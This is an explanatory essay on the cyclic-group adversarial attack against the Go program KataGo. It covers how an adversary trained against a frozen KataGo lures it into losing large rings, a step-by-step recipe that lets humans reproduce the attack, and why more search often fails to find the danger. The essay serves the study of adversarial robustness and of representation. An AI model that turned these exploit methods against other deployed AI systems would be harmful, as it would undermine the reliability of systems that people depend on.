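# Does KataGo misrepresent the Go board? Cyclic-group attacks as evidence of error in a game-playing agent

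## The game of Go, KataGo, and the question of error

KataGo is an open-source program for Go, the board game in which two players contest territory with black and white stones. David Wu published it in 2019, and no human can now match it in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it in July 2026, starting each game with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) quotes him as saying before the match that an even game against KataGo was currently impossible to win.

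Yet KataGo loses heavily to a player that most amateurs would beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program whose only skill is leading KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo could have saved the stones, as a human in its place would have. But its estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses just one move before the capture. Whether KataGo misrepresents the board depends partly on Go, partly on how KataGo works, and partly on what it takes for a state inside a machine to be false.

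### Groups, eyes and life

The full-size board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black moves first, and the players take turns placing one stone on an empty intersection, or point. Stones never move. A player may pass, and the game ends when both pass in succession. Each player then scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White usually gets 7.5 extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second.

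Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. Touching diagonally does not connect them. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four, a lone stone in the corner has two, and a pair side by side in the middle has six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board. If Black already has stones on three of the four points around a white stone, Black captures it by playing on the fourth.

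Some groups cannot be captured because they have two eyes, which are empty points that the group encloses. For example, Black might have four stones in a row on the second line, starting at the side of the board, and two more on the first line, directly below the second and fourth. The eyes are the corner point and the point between the two lower stones. White can fill every outside liberty but still cannot capture the group, because a white stone in either eye would have no liberties while the black group would still have the other eye. If the group had only one eye, White could then capture it by playing there and taking its last liberty.

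Most groups in a game do not have two finished eyes, and the question is whether they can make them. Suppose White has surrounded a black group whose only inner space is three empty points in a row. Black can make two eyes by playing the middle point, but not if White plays there first. With four points in a row, Black can make two eyes even if White moves first, because whenever White takes one of the two middle points, Black can take the other.

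With best play by both sides, a group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it and dead if its owner cannot save it. The moves the players will actually make don't matter. A black group with four inner points in a row is alive whether White is a champion or a beginner. If Black neglects it and the beginner captures it, it was still alive until Black neglected it. Likewise, a dead group is dead even if a weak opponent never captures it. Whether KataGo's ring is alive at a given moment is therefore a fact about the position, even when the opponent is a strange program that plays badly everywhere else.

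That fact may be hard to find out. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that the largest board with a rigorous solution is 5 by 5, or possibly 5 by 6, and that a proof for 7 by 7 is probably beyond present computers. Parts of the game do have exact answers, though. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) tested the program on endgame puzzles for which a solver computes the best moves and the exact score, so they could compare it with perfect play instead of with other players.

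In a capturing race, two opposing groups, neither with two eyes, shut each other in, and each can survive only by capturing the other. In the simplest kind, the groups share no liberties, and the one with more liberties wins. If Black has four and White three, Black wins even when White moves first. If both have three, whoever moves first wins. Wu notes that real races can also involve shared liberties, liberties that a player cannot fill without a preparatory move, eyes that count for different numbers of liberties depending on their size, and fights among three or four groups at once.

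A cyclic group, or ring, is a group that loops round and connects to itself, with enemy stones inside the loop. The smallest black ring that can surround a white stone without capturing it has ten stones, which outline a three-by-four rectangle. The white stone sits on one of the two inner points, and the other is empty. The rings in the games against KataGo are much larger. They typically have a white group inside with its own liberties and more white stones pressing from outside. White has to fill the ring's liberties both inside and outside the loop to capture it.

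The definitions of alive and dead apply unchanged to rings, but one shortcut players use can fail. An enclosed point is a false eye if the stones around it belong to separate groups and White can capture one of them by playing there. Wu describes the usual test, which is to look at the four points diagonal to the eye and call it false if the opponent controls two or more. Suppose two black groups together form a loop and meet at two such eyes. By the diagonal test both eyes are false. But each group borders both eyes, so a white stone played in either one would capture nothing and have no liberties, and Black lives. Players call this shape the two-headed dragon, and Wu remarks that it fools people too when they first meet it.

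Rings also differ in ways that affect their fate. KataGo's developer lists some of them in a comment on the post *Beyond the Board*: the ring's size; whether it has a big eye, a small eye or no eye; whether the group inside is dead, alive or undecided; and whether the ring is in a capturing race with a group outside.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo consists of a neural network, which evaluates a position in one pass, and a search, which uses the network to look ahead. Wu (2020) describes the design in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*.

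The network's input has 18 yes-or-no marks for each point of the board. They record whether a stone of either colour is there, whether its group has exactly one, two or three liberties, and where the last five moves went. Others show stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder (a chase in which every attacking move threatens immediate capture and the defender never escapes) and the moves that start one. Two marks show "pass-alive" areas, which are safe even if the opponent could make any number of moves in a row; the six-stone corner group above is an example. One mark shows moves that would break the rule against repeating a position. Ten more numbers give the komi, the rules in force and recent passes.

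So the network receives a good deal of ready-made Go knowledge, but its inputs leave out the facts that matter here. The liberty marks are the same for a group with four liberties and a group with fourteen, so the network has to work out the difference from the layout of the stones. Outside the pass-alive areas and the ladders, no input gives a group's status, and no input marks a ring. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked was convolutional, meaning that most of its layers compute the values at each point from the values at nearby points in the layer before. Combining facts about distant parts of a group therefore takes many layers, although Wu added a few layers that pool averages and maxima over the whole board. That design is no longer current, since KataGo's training site began moving self-play to transformer networks in August 2026.

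The network computes several outputs from this input. The policy output is a probability for each possible next move. The value output is the probability of winning. The ownership output is a number between −1 and 1 for each point on the board, which predicts which player will hold that point at the end of the game. Another output predicts the score.

All of them learn from self-play, in which KataGo plays against itself and its developers train the network on the results. In Wu's main run this meant 4.2 million games over 19 days. The policy learns to match the distribution of moves that the search preferred. The value output learns to predict who won the game that the position came from, and ownership who held each point when that game ended. KataGo does not resign in these games, so that there is always a final board to learn from. Training lowers a sum of penalties, of which these three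 matter most here:

$$-\sum_m \pi(m)\log\hat\pi(m)\;-\;1.5\sum_r z(r)\log\hat z(r)\;-\;\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{l,p} o(l,p)\log\hat o(l,p)$$

Here $\pi$ is the search's distribution over moves $m$, $z$ is the actual result $r$ (win or loss), $o$ indicates which player $p$ held point $l$ at the end of the game, $b$ is the width of the board, and hats mark the network's predictions. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A value output of 0.99 adds about 0.015 to the training loss if the game is won and about 6.9 if it is lost.

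Wu added the ownership target because, when KataGo loses a game by misjudging one region, the result alone doesn't show which region it was. Ownership corrects the network at the specific points it got wrong, so over millions of games the network has had specific feedback about which stones survive. But both the result and ownership targets come from games KataGo played against itself, and these can differ from what best play would have produced. This is one reason it is open to dispute what the value output is about.

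The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition is a playout, and the number of visits measures how much searching KataGo does before a move. At every position on the way down the tree, the search picks the move $c$ with the highest

$$V_c + 1.1\,P_c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_c}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of playouts that have gone through $c$, and $N$ is the total for all available moves. $P_c$ is the policy's probability for $c$. $V_c$ is the average of the search's evaluations of the positions it has reached through $c$, which range from near 1 for a sure win to near −1 for a sure loss. The second term steers the search towards moves with a high policy probability and few playouts.

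A hypothetical example shows how strongly the policy affects which moves the search examines. Suppose a position has had 100 playouts. The favourite move has a policy probability of 0.5, an average evaluation of 0.9, and 80 of those playouts. The one move that would rescue a threatened group has a probability of 0.01 and no playouts. Because an untried move has no average of its own, the search assigns it the position's average minus a deduction, which comes to about 0.72 if the moves already tried hold four fifths of the probability. The favourite then scores 0.97 and the rescue 0.83. If nothing else changes, the search first tries the rescue after nearly 400 playouts, and the same network then evaluates the resulting position.

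Ownership does not appear in this formula. Wang and colleagues state that it plays no part in choosing moves and serves only to speed up training, so a wrong ownership output cannot by itself lose a game. The predicted score does affect the choice of moves, because Wu's search adds a smaller reward for the expected margin to the reward for winning. A wrong ownership output can still be a symptom of an error that also affects value, because the network computes both from the same features in its last stage. It computes ownership point by point and value from a summary over the board.

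KataGo's raw network is a strong player even without search. The full system, which adds search, outplays professionals, but its estimated chance of winning also stays above 99 percent while its ring of stones is in danger.

### Being wrong and playing badly

A map that shows a bridge where there is none is wrong. Philosophers call the ink the vehicle, the physical thing that carries a message. The message, that there is a bridge at that spot, is the content, and it determines what would make the map true or false. A vehicle misrepresents when its content is false of the situation in which it occurs. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, starts from much the same idea, that a representation is an internal state of an agent that has content, or stands in for something.

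KataGo's candidate vehicles include the number at the value output, the ownership numbers at the points of the ring, and the activations in the middle of the network, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about the Go program Leela Zero, the maker of an older and smaller network reports that some of its activations, when he plotted them on the board, looked to a Go player very much like predicted territory.

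Identifying a vehicle does not yet show that it has content that can be wrong. Engineers use "representation" for any internal encoding that a model can work with, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that this is harmless until someone draws a philosophical conclusion from it. In this sense, KataGo represents the board simply because its activations depend on the board. But dependence alone leaves no room for error. Baker and colleagues give the example of a brain area that responds to faces and occasionally to electric outlets. If the area represents whatever its response correlates with, it represents "face or outlet" and is correct in both cases.

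The same thing can happen in Go. An activation might be high for groups that are safe and also for rings that are about to die. One could say that it means "safe" and is wrong about the rings, or that it means "safe, or a ring of the fatal kind" and has never been wrong. Landau and Keren trace this difficulty, the disjunction problem, to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. To show that KataGo misrepresents its ring, one needs a principled reason to prefer the first reading.

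KataGo's lost games do not by themselves show that it misrepresents the board, because a system can play badly without being wrong about anything. A program that picks legal moves at random loses group after group, but no state inside it represents those groups as safe, so it has no false state to find. KataGo's mistake looks different because it plays elsewhere while the ring is in danger, which would be sensible if the ring were safe. Baker and colleagues use this "as if" pattern to find misrepresentations. When a hand closes on empty air, for example, they look for the internal state that had the effect it would have had if an object were there.

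They also describe a case in which a state carries the right information but the rest of the system misuses it. KataGo might have activations that correctly track how few liberties the ring has left, while later layers respond to them in the wrong way. From outside, the games would look the same as if the activations themselves were wrong. Wins and losses alone can't distinguish these cases, but the experiments on KataGo also vary the amount of search, change single stones, and compare activations inside the network.

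This leaves three questions. Is KataGo wrong about whether the ring is alive, how many liberties it has, or who will win this particular game? Which theory of content implies that it is wrong about that, and rules out the reading on which it was never wrong? If some state in KataGo is false, is that a false belief or a lesser failing, such as a missing concept or a part that does not perform its function?

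## The attack and the games it won

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether training could find any weakness in a program as strong as KataGo. By their own account, they learned of its problem with rings only after their trained opponent, the adversary, had begun to exploit it, so nobody picked the positions in these games to fit a theory of what KataGo gets wrong. The adversary places stones or passes like any other player. Its opponent, the victim, is the 2022 network, the strongest that KataGo's developers had released with a reliable rating at the time.

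### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues kept most of KataGo's self-play procedure but had their adversary play against a copy of KataGo whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are frozen. They call this victim-play. The adversary's network learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn, because training it on KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.

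They allowed themselves to run any position through KataGo's network and use the output, but not to look at the weights. The adversary therefore could not start as a copy of KataGo. It started with random weights, in a much smaller network than the victim's: 6 blocks of layers with 96 channels each, against 40 blocks with 256. (A channel is one of the maps of the board that a layer computes.)

A network with random weights loses nearly every game to a strong opponent and learns little about how to win from those losses. KataGo's ownership target helps, because even a lost game shows who held each point at the end. A curriculum also helps, by matching the adversary against stronger and stronger opponents over 28 stages. The first opponent was a small, early KataGo network playing without search. Later networks followed, up to the 2022 network at the eleventh stage. After that, the victim network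 stayed the same and its search increased from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The adversary moved up a stage when it won more than half its games, or three quarters once the victim had begun to search.

The adversary also searches before it moves, but its search treats the opponent differently from KataGo's. KataGo's search assumes that the opponent will look for the best reply. The adversary's search runs KataGo's network on the simulated position and draws a reply at random from KataGo's policy output. If $V(c)$ is the value to the adversary of the position after reply $c$, on a scale from −1 to 1, the two searches tend towards different values for a position in which KataGo is to move:

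$$V_{\text{ordinary}} \approx \min_c V(c) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{adversary}} \approx \sum_c P_{\text{KataGo}}(c)\,V(c)$$

Suppose that White, the adversary, can start to surround a black ring, and that only one black reply saves it. An ordinary search eventually finds that reply and scores White's plan near −1. If KataGo's policy gives the reply a probability of 1 percent, the adversary's search scores the same plan at 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98, so a trap that any careful player would escape looks almost certain to work. The adversary can therefore find KataGo's blind spots without information about their causes. The method doesn't refer to rings, liberties, or KataGo's estimate of its own chances.

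The simulated replies come from the raw network, so they understate the strength of an opponent that searches. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs a complete KataGo search for every simulated reply. It models the victim exactly but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. They got their main results with the raw-network version.

The team's first adversary won differently, by inducing KataGo to pass too early. They patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory, and trained the adversary again. A team member recalls in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that they doubted the method could beat the patched program and considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because some of their processors were idle, and a few days later the adversary's win rate jumped.

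The adversary in that run found a broader attack before it settled on rings. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a 6-dan amateur, analysed games sampled at intervals through the training. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was consistently beating the 2022 network when the network played without search. It let KataGo build a large group with few liberties, surrounded that group with stones that KataGo could capture at once, and took the whole group when KataGo failed to defend. Some of these groups were rings but more were not. This attack won almost no games against KataGo at 4096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly built rings, and it began to win consistently against search only near 500 million, when its traps took more moves to complete. So the raw network also misjudges some large groups that are not rings, but its error on rings differs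 in that it persists through a good deal of search.

Training the adversary took 2,223 days of computing on one V100, a type of graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the 2022 network took at least 15,881, so the adversary used at most about 14 percent as much computing. An earlier version that used 7.6 percent as much computing as the network already won 94 percent of its games against KataGo at 4096 visits. The adversary played only about a million training games, under 2 percent of KataGo's 56.6 million, but the late ones took a lot of computing because the victim searched so much.

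### Results against the 2022 network

The finished adversary used 600 visits per move in every match. Wang and colleagues tested it against both the patched victim and KataGo as released, to make sure that the adversary was not exploiting the patch.

| KataGo's search per move | Version | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | patched | 1048 | 100% |
| None | released | 1000 | 100% |
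| 4096 visits | patched | 1052 | 95.7% |
| 4096 visits | released | 1000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | released | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | released | 50 | 72% |

By their estimate, the network is about as good as a weak professional without search and better than any human beyond roughly 128 visits. At ten million visits, it examines about 17,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary does and needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows rest on few games, and 36 wins in 50 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 58 to 84 percent. The adversary's win rate still clearly falls as the victim searches more, and tests on single positions help explain why. These results apply only to the 2022 network. KataGo networks later trained on ring positions beat this adversary in most games, but new adversaries then beat those networks, according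 to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

The adversary is a weak Go player, so general skill does not explain its wins over KataGo. Wang and colleagues ran it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2300 games and settled at around 17 kyu. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan upwards, so 17 kyu is novice level. Tony Wang, himself a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. The adversary was at some disadvantage against humans because its search still simulated KataGo's replies. But the attack does not transfer well even between different KataGo networks, and the team doubts that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much.

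Strange moves alone do not seem to explain KataGo's losses. The team wrote scripts that played random moves, stayed near the edge, filled the board in a spiral or copied KataGo's moves in mirror image. None worked well against the patched network, even when it played without search. The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, but it builds rings only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, and it wins only on those boards.

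The adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap, so the result depends almost entirely on whether it captures the ring. The scores of the sample games on the page *Cyclic attack* fit this. When KataGo plays without search, the adversary wins by between 106.5 and 137.5 points on a 361-point board. Its two sample losses to KataGo with ten million visits are by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

### One game in detail

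Pelrine annotated a typical win. KataGo, with the patch and 1600 visits per move, played Black against a slightly earlier version of the adversary. White's opening moves were poor by ordinary standards, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. A strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20 White began a manoeuvre that recurs throughout the adversary's games. White left a square block of four stones in one quarter of the board, where Black was strong enough that a normal player would call them dead. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this made the later stages easier for White, because a player that is strong in an area is more likely to ignore moves there.

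Dead stones normally stay on the board because the opponent can capture them when necessary. This is sound as long as the surrounding stones are safe. White began using the four stones at move 74, and over more than a hundred moves it surrounded the black stones that enclosed them in the top left. Those black stones were now an isolated group that formed a loop around the white ones, and the group had to escape, make two eyes or capture white stones to live.

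Black had many chances to do so. As late as move 189 it could have saved the group with a straightforward move and still won by a huge margin. Pelrine writes that any human at KataGo's normal level would find such moves trivially, and that someone who had played for a few months might too. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that the group could not be saved. The game lasted another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points, according to the project page *Game analysis*.

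The loop at move 189 was also missing one stone. Wang and colleagues think the network probably treats such a shape much like a complete ring, so the error may extend to groups that aren't strictly rings.

Only part of KataGo's play in this game was mistaken, although the team called the program "oblivious." Letting White keep the four dead stones was normal, and so was building the wall around them, at least at first. Leaving the wall undefended became an error only once White's encirclement was nearly complete.

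### KataGo's estimates during the games

KataGo typically stays nearly certain of winning until just before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured its errors with a prediction loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that KataGo gave to the side that eventually won. This is the training penalty on the value output without its weight. They plotted the average loss through the games of the 2022 network at 4096 visits, with KataGo's self-play games as a baseline. In games that the adversary won, the loss stayed well above the baseline for most of the game and came close to it only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. Since play usually continues after the ring is captured, this fits a collapse in KataGo's confidence at about the time of the capture.

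The curve compares KataGo's estimates with how the games ended. At move 74 of the annotated game, Black was far ahead and could still save its stones, so an estimate of 99 percent was a fair assessment of the position even though Black went on to lose. After move 189, the same estimate would have been wrong about both the position and the result. A high loss early in a lost game may therefore reflect only blunders that KataGo had yet to make, and is weak evidence that it had already misread the board.

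In another game from the same page as the annotated one, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances swung back and forth. KataGo played White with 4096 visits and lost a ring at move 273. Its estimate was 91 percent at move 248 and less than 1 percent at its next turn. The estimate was back above 99 percent at move 254, fell below 1 percent at move 266, returned to 99 at move 268 and dropped below 1 for good at move 272. The players were fighting a ko during these swings. In a ko, each side can capture a single stone in turn, but the rules forbid recapturing immediately, so a player must first make a threat elsewhere.

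Some of those swings may follow real changes, since a ko can decide whether a large group lives. But at move 266 KataGo rated a loss as nearly certain, and at move 268, five moves before it lost the ring, it again rated a win as nearly certain. If the full system has a state that represents the ring as safe, that state is not always stable. The search can apparently find the danger on one turn and miss it on the next.

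The adversary's estimates in these games change much more slowly and are less confident. Its network is far smaller than KataGo's, so the information needed for a more cautious forecast must have been on the board. But the adversary had trained on the results of games against KataGo, and part of its advantage may be knowledge of how KataGo tends to play rather than of the position.

### Human players and other programs

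A person can understand and use the attack, which does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and then played the attack himself without a computer's help. On KGS he faced JBXKata005, a bot that runs a custom version of KataGo and was then the strongest available on the server. He won 14 of 15 games. According to the project page *Human games*, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

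Pelrine then gave the same bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start, and won each time. With nine extra stones, a human professional would almost always beat any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement of the bot's group still had many gaps at move 141, and the bot could easily have made eyes inside it or captured important stones. It did neither and lost the group by move 227.

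Pelrine also beat a newer KataGo network at 100,000 visits per move. By move 36 he had a small group in place for KataGo to surround. At move 95 he had reached a position where Black's best move was to complete the ring, so KataGo was right to do so. Its error came afterwards, when it failed to respond as White surrounded the ring. The encirclement was complete by move 122. By move 210 nothing could save the ring, and KataGo resigned.

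*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer from early 2023, gives strong amateurs a recipe for the attack. The player makes a small group with barely enough room to live in the opponent's territory, lets the program surround it, and loosely surrounds the program's ring of stones. The player then starts to fill the ring's liberties, even if counting suggests that the capturing race is lost. The program usually plays elsewhere. The inner group can live in this recipe, whereas the adversary's four stones were dead by normal judgment, so the trap does not depend on whether the inner stones are alive or dead.

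Other players have since used the attack on several programs. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) lists wins against Sai and Fine Art, and Wang and colleagues add ELF OpenGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, an independent program that also learned from self-play, in one game at 100,000 visits and in 6 of 9 games at 4,096.

Against programs it had never trained on, the adversary did much worse than he did. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent), with both set to play above human level. One of the team, commenting on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, calculates that a player who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the best 250 in the world, yet this adversary loses to beginners. The adversary won its games by capturing rings, so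 these programs do have the weakness.

KataGo's developer ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions by hand and found that all of them "very massively misevaluate cyclic group situations just like KataGo". He thinks the rates were so low mainly because the adversary trained against KataGo and not against them, though their different habits of play may matter a little. An experienced Go player, commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, writes that while the trap is being laid, the program under attack has many moves that win almost equally well, and the adversary has in effect memorized which of them KataGo tends to play. A program that tends to play other moves may spoil the trap by chance. The adversary often blunders even after it reaches a winning position, because KataGo rarely punishes those blunders. Human attackers tend to close off every escape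 as soon as they are winning.

### What the games leave open

These games establish that the error is systematic, because it recurs over thousands of games, a person can learn to provoke it, and programs from other developers share it. The games are much weaker evidence of how any one program evaluates a ring on the board, because a program can misjudge the ring and still survive.

Pelrine looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In every one, the adversary had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately, or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo rescue the stones, sometimes because its search assumed an opponent that would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting to another group. KataGo might have recognized the danger, but a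 player with a large lead would make the same moves to finish the game, so Pelrine could not tell from the moves which explanation was right.

The earliest opponent in the curriculum, a far weaker player than the 2022 network, is a clearer case. As training went on and the attack improved against the later networks, the adversary won less often against this one. Pelrine doubts that this network judged the positions any better than the later ones did. When far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. If wins and losses measured understanding, this network would appear to understand these groups better than a network that can beat professionals.

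The losses don't show exactly what the error is either. KataGo's moves in the annotated game are consistent with a wrong liberty count, a correct count used wrongly, or a policy that never proposed the saving move for the search to examine. At move 189 the ring was still alive by the definition of life in Go, because Black was to move and could save it. So "KataGo took the ring to be alive" doesn't quite describe the mistake. KataGo was wrong about whether the ring needed a move.

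## Whether more search corrects the error

KataGo loses to the adversary less often when it searches more, but that alone does not show that a longer search detects the danger to the ring. Wang and colleagues give other reasons why the adversary's win rate might fall. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies less accurately as KataGo searches more, and it is unfamiliar with opponents that search far more than those it trained against. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more. Poor prediction explains at least part of the fall, since an earlier adversary won all its games when it ran a complete KataGo search for each simulated reply, and did worse with a prediction that took less computation.

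The team removed some of these complications by taking positions in which the ring was already in danger and varying only how long KataGo searched.

### The last chance to save the ring

Pelrine went through games that the 2022 network, with 1,600 visits per move, had lost to this earlier adversary. In ten of them he picked out the last position from which KataGo could still have won with best play by both sides. He looked for positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear-cut. In many others, a player can make a threat that the opponent has to answer, which postpones the decision without changing it.

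The team then searched each position with up to 500,000 visits and noted whether the top-ranked move was winning, losing or inconclusive. They did the same for six more lost positions in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's mistake.

| Visits | Ten positions: right | Inconclusive | Wrong | Six three-move traps: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
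| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first row follows from how Pelrine chose the positions, since KataGo had lost all these games at 1,600 visits. The other rows show that more search helps with the ring itself. Only one three-move trap remained unsolved at 500,000 visits. KataGo also failed to solve it at a million visits, but found the right move at 2.5 million and 10 million. Progress was not always steady. In one of the ten positions, KataGo had the right move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and the right one again at 250,000.

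Sixteen positions are too few to give a reliable success rate, and clear-cut positions may be easier or harder than typical ones. The verdicts also rest on one expert's analysis, because no solver can handle a full-size board. But KataGo's own search supported his analysis in 14 of the 16 positions, where, when run long enough, it settled on a move he had marked as winning.

### Longer traps and a billion visits

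The finished adversary had trained against opponents that searched much more, and its traps seemed to take more moves to complete. Wang and colleagues measured this with moves-to-capture, the number of moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the ring's capture. They counted the fastest line to the capture plus any delaying moves KataGo played, but not delays it could have tried and didn't, because it may have dismissed those with little search.

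In a sample of 25 games that KataGo lost to the earlier adversary at 1,600 visits, the mean moves-to-capture was 6.36, with a standard deviation of 2.87. In a sample of 25 games that it lost to the finished adversary at ten million visits, the mean was 8.36, with a standard deviation of 2.69. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4 percent of the time. The first sample included the six three-move traps, while no trap in the second took fewer than five moves.

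The samples differ in both the adversary and the amount of search, so we cannot tell from the comparison which made the traps longer. The finished adversary may have learned that short traps fail against a long search. Or KataGo may have escaped the short traps, leaving only long ones among its losses. Wang and colleagues think this selection effect is small, because the adversary won about three quarters of the games at ten million visits. Under either explanation, longer traps are harder for the search to detect.

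The hardest test used five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Pelrine again found the last chance to win in each, and the team gave KataGo a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. Without confirmation from the search, the judgment that these moves were mistakes depends more heavily on Pelrine's analysis than in the earlier tests. The team published the game records, so other players can check his analysis.

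These tests used the 2022 network. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a newer adversary won 56 percent of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, although that network had trained on ring positions. More search still lowered the adversaries' win rates, though by less for some than for others.

### Why the search misses a short trap

One explanation is that the capture lies further ahead than KataGo searches. Go programs seem to make errors of this kind. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black moves next and can win by following a simple rule, which is to connect two of its separate groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40 percent of the time. The team suspects this is because Black must follow the rule for a long time without a mistake.

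The need to look far ahead is a poor explanation for KataGo's errors in the three-move traps. After KataGo's mistake, White moves, KataGo replies and White captures the ring. Apart from delaying threats, proving that the mistake loses requires checking only White's first move, every legal reply and the capture that follows each one. With 150 legal replies, that is about 300 positions. Yet KataGo got all six traps wrong after 5,000 visits and four wrong after 100,000. It also did no better on them than on the other ten positions, which Pelrine had not chosen for their short traps.

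The alternative is that the network's own errors steer the search away from the refutation. Wu's formula for choosing which move to explore shows how this could happen. Consider the position just after KataGo's mistake, with White to move. The search scores an untried move at about 0.2 below the average for the position, once the moves already tried hold nearly all the policy probability. The bonus for exploring the move is $1.1\,P\sqrt{N}$, where $P$ is its policy probability and $N$ the number of playouts that have passed through the position. Ignoring the small bonus for the moves already tried, the search first tries the new move when

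$$N \approx \left(\frac{0.2}{1.1\,P}\right)^2$$

If the policy output gives White's trapping move a probability of 1 percent, the search needs about 330 playouts to find it. At 0.1 percent it needs about 33,000, since a tenfold drop in probability requires a hundred times as many playouts.

Trying the move once may change little, because the network can go on rating the ring as safe. Suppose that the move's average evaluation stays below that of White's favourite move by a gap $\Delta$. The search keeps returning to it only occasionally, and the number of playouts $n$ that it receives is roughly

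$$n \approx \frac{1.1\,P\sqrt{N}}{\Delta}$$

Now suppose that a longer trap requires two white moves, each with a probability of 1 percent, and that the gap is 0.02. The search tries the second move only after about 330 playouts have reached the position where White can play it. Even if KataGo has only one sensible reply in between, the first move receives that many playouts only after a total of about 360,000. The second unlikely move therefore raises the number of playouts needed to find the trap from hundreds to hundreds of thousands.

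These probabilities are hypothetical, and the team's tables record only the type of move that the search ranked first. Still, the calculation shows how the search could miss a trap with a 300-position proof even after tens of thousands of visits. Finding the capture is also not enough, because the search averages its evaluations and KataGo's choice of move depends on how many playouts each move has received. The unfavourable evaluations must outweigh thousands of earlier favourable ones before the saving move can overtake the move ranked first.

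The same difficulty affects tree search without neural networks. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) defines a search trap as a wrong move after which the opponent has a fairly simple winning strategy, and reports that such traps are common even in grandmaster chess. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews earlier arguments that a standard form of this search tends to misjudge positions with short traps.

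Steering also explains why the length of a trap matters, since a longer trap usually contains more moves that the network rates as unlikely. The difference in moves-to-capture therefore doesn't favour distance over steering. Both explanations depend on the network being wrong. If its value output showed the ring as lost immediately after the mistake, KataGo would need to look only one move ahead.

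More search can even make KataGo's choice of move worse. Husna and Müller tracked its search on some of their endgame puzzles, using a stronger network from 2023. In one puzzle, the search settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits and later abandoned it for a losing one. In another, which had a single winning move, almost all visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move. These puzzles involve no rings, and some can take more than 60 moves to solve, so the length of the solutions may contribute to the errors. But Husna and Müller found that in the first puzzle KataGo's evaluations did not distinguish winning moves from losing ones at all. There is no reason to expect a longer search that relies on such evaluations to converge on the right move within any practical number of visits.

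### Errors of the network and errors of the full system

Search can correct the network because it applies the rules of the game and evaluates later positions, which the network may judge better. For example, the team's first adversary beat the raw network by luring it into passing too early. After its last move in those games, the network put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent, although it was about to lose. The attack stopped working once KataGo searched 32 visits or more. Search can find the error by looking one move ahead, where the opponent also passes, the game ends, and the actual result replaces the network's estimate. Capturing a ring doesn't end the game, but it removes the ring and leaves a position that the network can judge.

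When more search finds the saving move, the full system corrects an error in the raw network. This error can be detected from KataGo's own outputs alone. The network rates a position as nearly won for Black, but rates the position after the capture as lost for Black. If White can force the second position from the first, the two ratings cannot both be right.

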